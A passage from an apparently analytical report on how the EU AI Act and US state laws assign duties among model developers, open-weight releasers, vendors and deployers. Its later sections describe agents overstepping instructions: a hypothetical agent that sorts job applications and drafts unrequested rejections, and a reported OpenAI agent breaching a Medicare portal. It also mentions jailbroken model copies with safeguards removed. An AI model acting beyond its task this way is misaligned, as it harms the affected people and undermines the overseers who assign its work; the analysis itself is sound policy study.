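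The employer's disclosures are limited in the same way as the landlord's. It has to give a rejected applicant details such as the tool's version and the sources of personal data only to the extent that the vendor supplied them, so the applicant gets less information when the vendor supplies less. A vendor that withholds information must notify the employer, and an employer that withholds a trade secret must notify the applicant. But the statute doesn't clearly require the employer to tell the applicant that the vendor withheld something, so the applicant may not realise that the disclosure is incomplete.

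Human review has a similar gap. Where commercially reasonable, the employer must let the applicant ask for a review by someone with enough information to understand the main factors behind the score. The vendor must provide instructions for this review, but the list of required documents does not expressly include those factors. An employer could therefore appoint a reviewer who has the authority to overrule the tool but cannot find out why the applicant scored low. These gaps come from Colorado's statute alone.

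### What suppliers disclose in practice

Public disclosure by the large model companies is patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company describes its training data or gives guidance on responsible use to developers who build on its model. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

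The fall partly reflects changes in measurement. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. But some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and a vendor cannot investigate it alone. Companies published many evaluations of their models, but often with too little detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a vendor can't tell whether a high-scoring model was trained on the answers.

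The index measures what companies publish, and a lab may give paying customers more information privately. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that customer demand can make suppliers more open. Contracts would be better evidence, but most are confidential.

Regulators have only recently begun to check the labs' documentation. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects.

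The EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient. If a regulator that can impose fines had to ask for more, a small vendor is unlikely to get fuller information just by asking. But the regulator wanted details of security incidents, which are more sensitive than most of what a hiring vendor needs, and the reported subjects of the requests don't show whether labs give their customers adequate documentation.

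Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. A vendor that receives nothing useful from the lab supplying its model can now complain to the Office, which can demand the documents. Small companies may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on, so a low number of complaints would not prove that the documentation is good.

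Interviews suggest that many buyers currently rely on trust. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI*, and ten raised the problem of having to place "blind faith" in other companies' compliance. The researchers found participants through their own professional networks, so the proportion may not hold for the industry as a whole. Inexperience probably does not explain the concern, because all 15 worked in organisations that already used AI in their core business.

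## Open-weight releases

Sharing information is harder still for a company that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the company may not know who its customers are. Its only agreement with them is usually the licence that comes with the files. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, tighten its safeguards quickly or withdraw it, but it can do none of these things to copies of the weights that other people hold.

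The French company Mistral first offered its Large 4 model through its own servers. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights. Mistral published them on 29 October. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, relays Mistral's warning that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems. Mistral plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months, but people who run the weights themselves will benefit only if they install new versions, which someone planning an attack has no reason to do.

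### What the AI Act waives

Four provisions of the AI Act treat open-source releases more leniently.

| Article | What it waives | Where the waiver stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2(12) | The whole Act, for AI systems under a free and open-source licence | High-risk systems, prohibited practices and the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 25(4) | The written agreement between a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system | General-purpose models |
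| 53(2) | Technical documentation of a general-purpose model for the authorities and for companies that build on it | Models with systemic risk |
| 54(6) | The authorised representative that a model provider outside the EU must appoint | Models with systemic risk |

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission justifies the last two waivers by saying that open models help research and growth, and that publishing a model's parameters, architecture and usage information already makes it transparent. But weights reveal little about training data, so the releaser must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

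A company that builds on the model loses less information than the table suggests, because the releaser must publish the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means needed to build it into a system to qualify for the waivers. The authorities lose more, because the documentation they could otherwise request includes the results of the model's evaluation. Openness also seems a poor reason to excuse a foreign releaser from appointing a representative. Publishing weights doesn't give the AI Office anyone in the EU to contact, and according to KIberblick, the best open models come from China.

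Article 25(4) creates the opposite problem because its exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A lab that publishes one must make a written agreement with every company that builds it into a high-risk system, including companies it has never heard of. The licence is the only document that could reach them all. It might count as the agreement if it listed the information and help the lab offers, but ordinary licences don't list these.

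The European Commission's consolidated text also makes it less clear whether specialised open models are exempt, because the 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the supplies that Article 25(4) covers but not to those it exempts. An open model that only reads X-rays is probably still exempt as a component, though a lawyer could now argue that it isn't.

### Open models with systemic risk

Anyone who releases a model that poses systemic risk gets none of the exemptions for general-purpose models and must meet all the extra obligations for models with systemic risk, whatever the model's licence allows.

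Large 4 probably falls into this group. Franzen reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and Mistral achieved 35% of that, the total is:

4,000 chips × 5.2 million seconds × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The 35% figure is an assumption, and if the true figure were less than about 20%, the total would fall below the threshold.

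Many of the duties depend on control that a provider gives up when it releases a model's weights openly, so nearly every useful measure has to be taken before release. The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market. Mistral could delete its official files and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but it could not delete copies on other people's computers. A provider must also protect its model against theft, which does little once anyone may download it.

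Older models raise the same difficulty. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. By then people will have been copying and altering some of them for years.

### Which licences count as open source

Under the Commission's guidelines, a free and open-source licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The licence may require people to credit the author or to share altered versions on the same terms. The releaser may check downloaders' identities for security, but these checks cover only the first recipients, because downloaders must be free to pass the model on.

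A licence fails the test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires separate commercial licences for particular uses, or requires an additional licence above a certain number of users. The Commission also looks for hidden payment, for example when a model is available only through a website that shows advertisements.

Mistral's modified MIT licence lets people use, alter and pass on Large 4, but a company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate licence for any commercial use. Amazon released its Ergo model under similar terms on 1 December 2026. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a company that offers Ergo to others through a hosted service needs a separate contract if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Both clauses look like the separate commercial licences on the Commission's list, so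 both companies probably owe the full documentation.

These clauses presumably exist for commercial reasons, but they could also improve safety. Ergo's smallest official version is 626 gigabytes, far too large for a home computer, so many people will use it through a host. A releaser with contracts could require hosts to install updates and report misuse. Such a clause counts against the releaser under the AI Act's test. That seems acceptable, since a company able to negotiate with cloud providers also has the resources to write documentation.

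### Use policies and standard licences

Some open-weight releases come with an acceptable-use policy. Ergo's policy forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards and describes the model as neither intended nor tested for high-risk uses under the AI Act, such as selecting job applicants. KIberblick concludes that anyone who builds a tool for such a use bears the risk alone. That is roughly true in practice, though Amazon might still owe the builder some help under Article 25(4).

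Such policies fit badly with standard open-source licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Open Source Initiative, which approves these licences, does not allow them to discriminate between fields of use. The Commission, however, accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. A licence can therefore be open source under the AI Act but not by the software industry's usual definition. This difference has little effect on duties under the Act, which applies its own test.

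Enforcement is a bigger problem. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, that copyright may not protect model weights, and that releasers often have no practical way to detect or remedy misuse. On 2 December, one day after Amazon released Ergo, KIberblick reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. People who use these versions are in breach of the licence, but Amazon would have to identify them before it could enforce it.

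### One model in four hands

Suppose a European lab publishes a general-purpose model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model poses no systemic risk and runs on a good home computer. A two-person company downloads it from a hosting site, fine-tunes it on posts from a home-repair forum and uploads the result with a one-line description. A man downloads the fine-tuned version and asks how to replace his fuse box. The lab's model would have told him to call an electrician, but this version gives him instructions that leave out a vital step. The omission causes a fire that spreads to a neighbour's flat.

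| Who | Duties under the AI Act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Copyright policy; summary of training content; public information on usage | Test the original and warn that fine-tuning may weaken its caution |
| The hosting site | None as a provider | Ask for better descriptions; remove the page, though not the copies |
| The two-person company | None on the model, because its fine-tuning falls far below the one-third compute test | Test its own version |
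| The man | None, because his use is personal | Very little |

The company is best placed to prevent the fire. It knows what data it used and could have tested its version of the model with fifty questions about electrical work in an afternoon, but the Act does not require it to.

Openness explains only part of this gap. If the company had put the model into an app, it would be the provider of an AI system. If it released the app under an open-source licence, Article 2(12) would leave it with little more than the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. But a rival selling a closed app for home repairs would also have no duty under the Act to test the app's advice, because home repair is not a high-risk use. The open release makes it harder for anyone to learn of the fault and correct it in every copy.

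The Commission treats whoever uploads a model as its provider, not the site that hosts it. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, the site must let people report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knowingly leaves such content up. A model that gives poor electrical advice is not obviously illegal, so reporting one might achieve nothing.

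When a company downloads an open-weight model, connects it to a live database and lets it act in repeated steps for the company's own use, the company would normally be both the provider and the deployer of the resulting system. Osmond and Jego (2026) therefore overstate the problem in *Mind the Gap* when they argue that the separation between the two roles collapses in such cases. Their argument is stronger if it is about capacity, because the company takes on a provider's duties without anyone to ask about the model.

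### The same release under US state laws

Colorado's law would give none of the four a role, because advice on a fuse box is not a consequential decision. If an employer in Denver instead downloaded the lab's model and built its own tool for ranking applicants, the employer would be a deployer. It would not be a developer, because the tool stays in-house, and neither would the lab, because it never marketed the model for hiring. If the two-person company had published a version meant for ranking CVs, the exclusion for component makers without actual knowledge would probably protect the company, since downloads are often anonymous. The employer would have to explain its rejections but could not expect documents from anyone.

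The AI Act would require much more of an employer in Dublin that did the same. As both provider and deployer, it would have to meet all the high-risk requirements once they apply. These include requirements on the quality of training data, which nobody in Denver has to meet and which the Dublin employer may be unable to meet because only the lab has seen the data.

California's and New York's frontier laws don't apply to the lab because its model is far too small. They don't apply to Large 4 either, because by the estimate above its training used only about a fifth of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That threshold is the same whether or not the weights are open. A releaser that crossed it could publish the required safety report as easily as any other developer, but would have more trouble learning about incidents.

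California's SB 942 conflicts with standard licences such as the Apache licence. A covered provider must revoke the licence of a customer that removes the feature for marking AI-generated images, but the Apache licence grants its rights irrevocably. A provider that releases an image generator under that licence could not comply, though it could avoid the conflict by choosing another licence. Even then, revocation would not delete the customer's copy. The state's duty on hosting platforms, which starts in January 2027, may be more effective because a platform controls its own pages.

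### How many copies there are

Nobody knows how many altered versions of open-weight models exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and changes them by further training, merging or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from, reports that Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and cites earlier research which found that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent. The models without a documented parent include both originals and derivatives whose makers did not disclose that they were derived.

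Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed the listings of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 documented descendants over five generations. Only 18 were based directly on IBM's model, so most of the family came from people who modified someone else's modified version. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) searched for derivatives of four popular small models and found about 2,700 whose listings identified the model they were based on.

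### What survives copying

Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to drift from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones between a model and its descendants, sometimes contrary to the terms of the original. Models under Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, tend to have descendants under Apache 2.0. A person who downloads such a descendant may never see Meta's use policy. Amazon requires its licence to accompany every copy of Ergo, but these findings suggest that many people will ignore the requirement.

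Many models have no use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but their model cards (the descriptions on their pages) do not mention it.

Of the 500 popular models, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% specifically addressed safety, though often only with a general warning that the model might produce harmful content. Across the whole site, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, with a median length of about 240 words. Child models' cards tend to be shorter than their parents' and rely more on templates. Some short cards may link to the parent's card, so length is only a rough measure of how much a reader can find out.

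Software can recover some of a model's lost history by comparing its parameters with those of other models. In September 2024, users did this with Reflection-70B, a model advertised as a breakthrough, and the results contradicted its maker's claims. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, which is sensible if authorities ever use one to assign duties.

### What fine-tuning does to safety

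Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models on Dolly and Alpaca, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers, and measured how harmful their responses were. It repeated the Alpaca training five times, changing only the random starting point. The open models became less safe, but OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers could fine-tune only through the company's own service, became less harmful.

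The researchers suggest that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, whose log recorded a safety evaluation, but they could not see enough of the process to be sure. Training the closed model on Alpaca cost $17.42, so the difference probably doesn't come from how much effort each side made. If the explanation is right, a company that keeps control of its weights can check every customer's version, which the lab in the fuse-box example could not do.

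A parent model's weaknesses, by contrast, tend to persist after fine-tuning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites an experiment in which hostile prompts designed against a model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models did. An attacker who studies one popular open model can therefore learn something about the thousands of models derived from it.

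It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Safety Direction Adapter* measured the loss of safety in published derivatives, but typically chose only three or four well-documented ones for each model. Such a sample is more likely to miss carelessly made versions, which are probably the ones to worry about.

### Whether releasers should owe more

People who want stronger duties on releasers can argue that releasers should have to act before release because they cannot act afterwards. Before release, one company controls the only copy and knows how it trained the model. Afterwards, thousands of people control copies, and most of them know little about the model. Any flaw left in the model at release may pass to every model built from it, so fixing it beforehand protects them all. One thorough test also takes far less work than thousands of small ones. Mistral, for example, tested Large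 4 on three sets of cybersecurity prompts and published the results with the weights. It reports that the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests, the highest rate among the open models it compared.

Their opponents answer that a releaser cannot test for uses it has never heard of. The lab had no reason to examine advice on fuse boxes from a version that did not yet exist. If the law held the lab responsible for every copy, the lab would have a duty it could not perform, and its safest response would be to publish nothing. That would hurt the customers Amazon (2026) describes, who want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. This matters to a hospital that may not send records elsewhere. Research would suffer too. The fine-tuning study could examine the open models in detail but could explain little about why the closed one behaved differently. And people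 who want a model without safeguards could still download one from a less careful releaser.

Each argument is sound within its scope, because the two mostly concern different duties. A releaser can test a model for severe dangers, test how ordinary fine-tuning affects its safeguards, and publish the results, but it cannot supervise what strangers do with their copies. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the work before release achieves. The bypassed versions of Ergo suggest that training a model to refuse requests does little to stop a determined person. But the same training still protects people who use the model as released, and with a published warning, the two-person company could have known what to check.

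The AI Act comes close to this division for the largest models. For smaller ones, it exempts releasers from documenting their tests, one of the few safety tasks they can fully perform. Restoring that duty for companies that release models commercially would add little work, because most will have tested their models anyway. Extending a duty to everyone who fine-tunes a model would be much harder to justify. It would cover not only the two-person company but also hobbyists and students on a site with millions of models, and no authority could check more than a handful of them.

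## General-purpose models and agents used outside any stated purpose

A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more control than one that publishes the weights, but it still can't know in advance everything customers will do with the model, though much of the AI Act is written as if it could. Recruitment software is high-risk because its provider sells it for recruitment, but a chat assistant that compares CVs just as well might fall outside the high-risk rules because its provider sells it for general office work.

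### Whose purpose counts

Under Article 3(12), a provider sets a system's intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider has to classify the system before selling it. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Classifying by intended purpose works well for a product with a single use, because the vendor of a tool for ranking job applicants knows to test it on applications.

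The documents for a general-purpose assistant may describe drafting, summarising, coding and almost any other office task. Schnurr writes that such a system has no initial conformity assessment. An authority that suspects a customer has changed the system's purpose therefore has no assessed purpose to compare with the new one.

Two readings of the law differ on who would hold the duties. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user defines the intended purpose of a tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, because the user decides what to do with it. The user may then take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) starts with the provider's materials instead. If they present a system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as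 part of the intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the start, particularly if such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

The Commission's reading is closer to Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended "by the provider". But it fits poorly with another part of the Act, which has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside the intended purpose. The draft itself says the two should be kept apart, yet treating a foreseeable use as intended because the provider failed to exclude it comes close to merging them.

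The draft is not binding. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Until then, the maker of an assistant and its customers can each find support for the view that the other is responsible, a dispute that comes from the AI Act alone.

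### An office assistant in the personnel department

Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees, without anyone deciding to buy a recruitment tool. Personnel staff still screen and rank job candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees.

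The employer might nevertheless become the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25(1)(c) applies to a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, but only if the system was not high-risk already. Under the draft guidelines, an assistant sold for every kind of office work without exclusions would already be high-risk, so its maker would be the provider and the employer would be a deployer. Using the assistant for recruitment could make the employer the provider only if the maker had clearly excluded that use.

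If the maker did exclude it, the result could depend on how much use is needed to change a system's purpose, as the table shows.

| What personnel staff do | With a low threshold | With a high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise one long CV | The employer might become the provider | No change of role |
| Request a table comparing twenty candidates' skills, experience and degrees | The employer becomes the provider | No change of role |
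| Ask which five candidates look strongest, then read those CVs | The employer becomes the provider | Doubtful |
| Use a shared prompt to rank all applicants for every vacancy | The employer becomes the provider | The employer becomes the provider |

The last row is nearly the same as Schnurr's earlier example of a company that builds a recruiting tool from a chat system, except that here a person pastes in the CVs.

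Two other rules affect the rows above it. Article 6(3) can exempt a system that only performs a preparatory task, which should help with the summary. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, and profiling includes using software to evaluate someone's performance at work, so a table comparing candidates' abilities might count as profiling. Having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't help the employer either, because Arthur Cox reports that under the draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

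Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. An employer with 40 staff would need a conformity assessment and a quality management system because one recruiter had asked a model for a table. The employer would do this work badly because it knows little about the model. Many employers would never learn that the rule applied to them, and authorities could not realistically check them all.

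A high threshold also has drawbacks for job applicants. If the assistant is not high-risk, the AI Act doesn't require the employer to tell applicants about it, assign trained staff to oversee it or explain its part in a rejection. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but the Act would not require anyone to test whether the assistant favours one group. A high threshold would also give employers a reason to choose less suitable software, because they could avoid a deployer's duties for high-risk systems by having a cheap assistant compare applicants instead of buying a properly assessed recruitment tool.

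A sensible threshold would probably depend on whether the assistant evaluates candidates and whether the employer organised or knowingly tolerated the practice. Rankings would usually meet the threshold, while summaries would not. Comparison tables would be harder to classify, because the choice of columns can determine who looks best. A test based on knowledge would also make a manager who never asks how recruiters work safer than one who does. Colorado's rule on component makers already shows this weakness.

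In another of Schnurr's examples, university teaching staff use an AI assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers by hand against those solutions. Evaluating students is a high-risk use, but it is unclear whether writing the solutions is closely enough connected to evaluation to count as one. If a solution is wrong, students could lose marks for correct answers even though no AI system has read their work.

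### How acceptable-use policies shift duties

Nannini and colleagues describe two options for a company that sells a general platform for building AI agents. It can restrict the platform's purpose by contract and by technical means, for instance by excluding employment, credit and healthcare, or it can design the platform to meet the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. If the company does neither and a customer puts the platform to a high-risk use, the company could take on a provider's obligations, or at least a duty to help that customer comply.

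For a provider, restricting an assistant's stated purpose is much easier than meeting the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Clearly excluding high-risk uses can keep the assistant out of that category. Under Article 25(2), it can also release the provider from having to help a customer that ignores the exclusion.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider could not avoid high-risk classification by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote that use. For example, an assistant would still be high-risk if its terms forbid use in recruitment but its website shows a manager comparing CVs with it. The Commission wants providers to describe limits clearly and consistently across all their materials. The classification would not depend on whether the provider detects or blocks the excluded use.

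Colorado's statute refers to acceptable-use policies directly. Under the Colorado General Assembly's 2026 law, a tool that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions or generate other content is not automated decision-making technology (ADMT) if it meets two conditions:

- it is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision;
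- it is subject to an acceptable-use policy that prohibits using its content in such a decision.

Suppose an employer in Denver ignores the supplier's policy and has a chatbot rank job applicants. Whether the law covers this use depends on who counts as "a person". If the term includes the employer, the first condition fails once the employer intends to use the chatbot for hiring. The chatbot then becomes ADMT, and the employer becomes a deployer that must notify applicants and explain rejections. If the term means only the supplier, the chatbot remains outside the law, and the employer has no deployer duties despite breaking the policy.

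The first reading has better support in the text. In the section on liability, where the legislature meant only the supplier, it wrote "by the developer". That section also addresses deployers that use ADMT in ways the developer did not intend. But an employer could reply that this reading makes the exclusion nearly redundant. A chatbot that nobody intends to use for consequential decisions would rarely be covered ADMT anyway, and courts tend to avoid readings that make a provision pointless. The attorney general can clarify this by rule.

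It is also uncertain whether the exclusion covers an assistant that only a company's own staff use. The exclusion refers to technology that communicates with "consumers", but it may cover such an assistant because the statute counts employees as consumers.

The table compares the two laws when a supplier has clearly ruled out hiring and an employer ranks applicants anyway.

| | AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | Colorado |
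|---|---|---|
| Employer's role | Provider of a high-risk system, and its deployer | Deployer on the better reading; otherwise none |
| What the supplier owes the employer | No help under Article 25(2); possibly some under Article 25(4) | No documentation |
| What the applicant should get | A system that meets the high-risk requirements, and an explanation | Notice, an explanation and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
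| Main weakness | The employer may be unable to meet the requirements | The employer may have little to explain, or no duty to explain it |

The AI Act therefore gives the employer more duties than it can probably perform, while Colorado gives it fewer but might release it altogether.

### Deliberate misuse

Employers that misuse an assistant are often careless, but some people misuse AI on purpose. Someone who defrauds pensioners with messages written by a chatbot is guilty of fraud, whatever role the AI Act gives them. Whether the chatbot's provider should have made the fraud harder is a separate question. The provider may have neglected a safeguard, or done everything the law requires and still been outwitted. There may be a responsibility gap if nobody had a duty to take reasonable precautions, but not merely because a criminal ignored the rules.

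The AI Act's preventive duties for model providers are mostly in Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. Nannini and colleagues report that a model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether the Commission designates it as posing such a risk.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Under the Code, the company doesn't have to prevent every misuse, but it must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and add safeguards where needed. It might filter requests, train the model to refuse some of them, or give only certain customers access.

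The Code also addresses the problem of many hands within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. These requirements are close to Thompson's proposal to name an overseer in advance.

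These duties would probably not help the pensioners. The AI Act limits systemic risk to the most capable models and to harms that can spread at scale. Article 53 does not require the provider of a smaller model to make fraud harder. The company that turns the model into a chatbot must tell people they are talking to AI, but a fraudster can easily get around this by copying the text into an email. The AI Act alone therefore makes no one responsible for preventing small-scale misuse. That may be reasonable for a tool with many harmless uses, but a company that runs a chatbot can at least look for obvious fraud on its own servers.

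### Grok and the ban on intimate images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok's maker, xAI, belonged to the same corporate group as X. The AI Act's high-risk rules were of little use because editing photographs is not on the list of high-risk uses. Its transparency rules would at most have required labels, and a labelled image can still humiliate the person in it.

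The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendments contained no ban on such systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament included an equivalent. The final recitals on the ban mention "nudification" applications but not Grok, though the timing suggests the scandal had some influence.

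In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council set different tests for providers and deployers under the ban, which, as noted earlier, does not appear to reach purely personal use. The law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* makes it sound as if a company's role doesn't matter, because it summarises the ban as covering the sale, putting into service or use of these systems from 2 December 2026.

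| Role | What the ban covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Supplying a system intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks adequate safeguards | Developing the technical ability to generate images |
| Deployer | Using any system for the purpose of making such material | Accidental results; lawful use of a system with poor safeguards |

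The ban solves the problem of intended purpose for this one kind of harm, and it places the duty of prevention on the provider, the company best able to carry it out. A provider can breach the ban even if its advertising never mentions intimate images and its policy forbids them. If ordinary requests to Grok reliably produced such images after 2 December, xAI would need to show that its safeguards were adequate. Under recital 12, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. A provider that controls access through a website or platform may also have to follow up reports of misuse.

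Even so, the ban would not cover everything that Grok's users did. For adults, it covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The recital expressly excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts, which would include many of the bikini pictures. Child sexual abuse material falls under a separate ban with the same start date. How the amended rule applies still depends on each party's role.

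### Agents and purposes that nobody chose

Grok's users asked for the images they got, but an AI agent may do something its user never requested, because it plans its own steps towards a goal and acts through other software. Schnurr considers a general-purpose assistant whose provider adds planning and the use of outside tools. Once connected to a company's systems, the assistant might carry out tasks that would be high-risk if purpose-built software performed them.

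For example, a manager might tell an agent to clear the backlog in the personnel inbox. The agent finds 300 job applications, sorts them into three folders by how promising they look, and drafts rejections for everyone in the least promising folder. This gives the manager a shortlist they didn't ask for.

Article 25(1)(c) applies to someone who changed the system's purpose, but the manager did not ask for a shortlist, and the agent's maker may have excluded recruitment from its permitted uses. The agent itself cannot be the provider, because only a person or organisation can hold that role. Schnurr considers the article poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation using it. The problem resembles Matthias's lift, except that the agent can surprise its owner through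 planning alone, without having learned anything since its release.

The case against the employer is stronger than this suggests. The employer gave the agent access to an inbox full of applications, and somebody could have looked at the folders before the rejections went out. If the employer keeps using the shortlist after someone notices, it has adopted the new purpose, however that purpose arose, but responsibility is harder to assign for the period before then.

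According to Arthur Cox, under the draft guidelines the Commission would assess agents that coordinate linked actions as a single system if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. An employer could not avoid the rules by having one agent read job applications and another sort them. This settles whether the combined system is high-risk, but not who its provider is when the agents come from different companies.

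Nannini and colleagues, in their April 2026 paper *AI Agents Under EU Law*, approach agents through the rules on substantial modification. They distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can vary after release:

- The agent chooses among documented tools or uses information from the current session. If the provider foresaw and tested this, it is not a substantial modification.
- The agent keeps learning from its work in a way that changes the model. If the provider did not assess this beforehand, it may be a substantial modification.
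- The agent's behaviour drifts. It finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up memories that gradually change what it does.

Drift is the hardest to fit into the law. EU product safety law treats a modification as an event, such as a software update, but drift has no clear starting point and involves no new release. Nannini and colleagues call this the deepest structural tension in the current framework. They conclude that under current law, a provider can't lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if it can't trace the agent's drift. That conclusion is premature as of December 2026, because the high-risk requirements don't start to apply until December 2027, but the argument is persuasive for the period after that.

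A provider should regularly record an agent's tools, memory and permissions, and check its behaviour against what the provider originally assessed. The surrounding software should enforce restrictions, because a model may not follow a written instruction such as not to delete files. For example, an agent that only summarises emails should be able to read them but not send or delete them.

Access rights may therefore limit an agent's purpose better than an acceptable-use policy can. An agent that can't open the personnel inbox can't sort job applicants. But the provider designs the available permissions and the employer decides which to grant, so the limit depends on both. If the provider offers only full access or none, even a careful employer can't grant just the access the agent needs.

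Nannini and colleagues describe a further gap for agents that are not high-risk. On their reading, no EU law requires anyone to make sure in advance that such an agent is safe for the people it affects. They argue that the EU's General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't cover standalone software. The Cyber Resilience Act does, but it deals with cybersecurity rather than harm from an agent's normal operation. The gap comes from the limited scope of each law rather than from conflicting definitions.

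### The Medicare breach and Anthropic's tests

Two events in 2026 show how these roles apply when an agent does something nobody intended. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

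Under the AI Act's definition, the deployer would be whoever was using the agent under their own authority. If a customer gave the agent its task, the customer would be the deployer and OpenAI the provider. If OpenAI's own staff gave it the task, OpenAI could hold both roles. Exceeding its instructions does not by itself take an agent outside its deployer's authority, because the agent would then have no deployer just when the role mattered.

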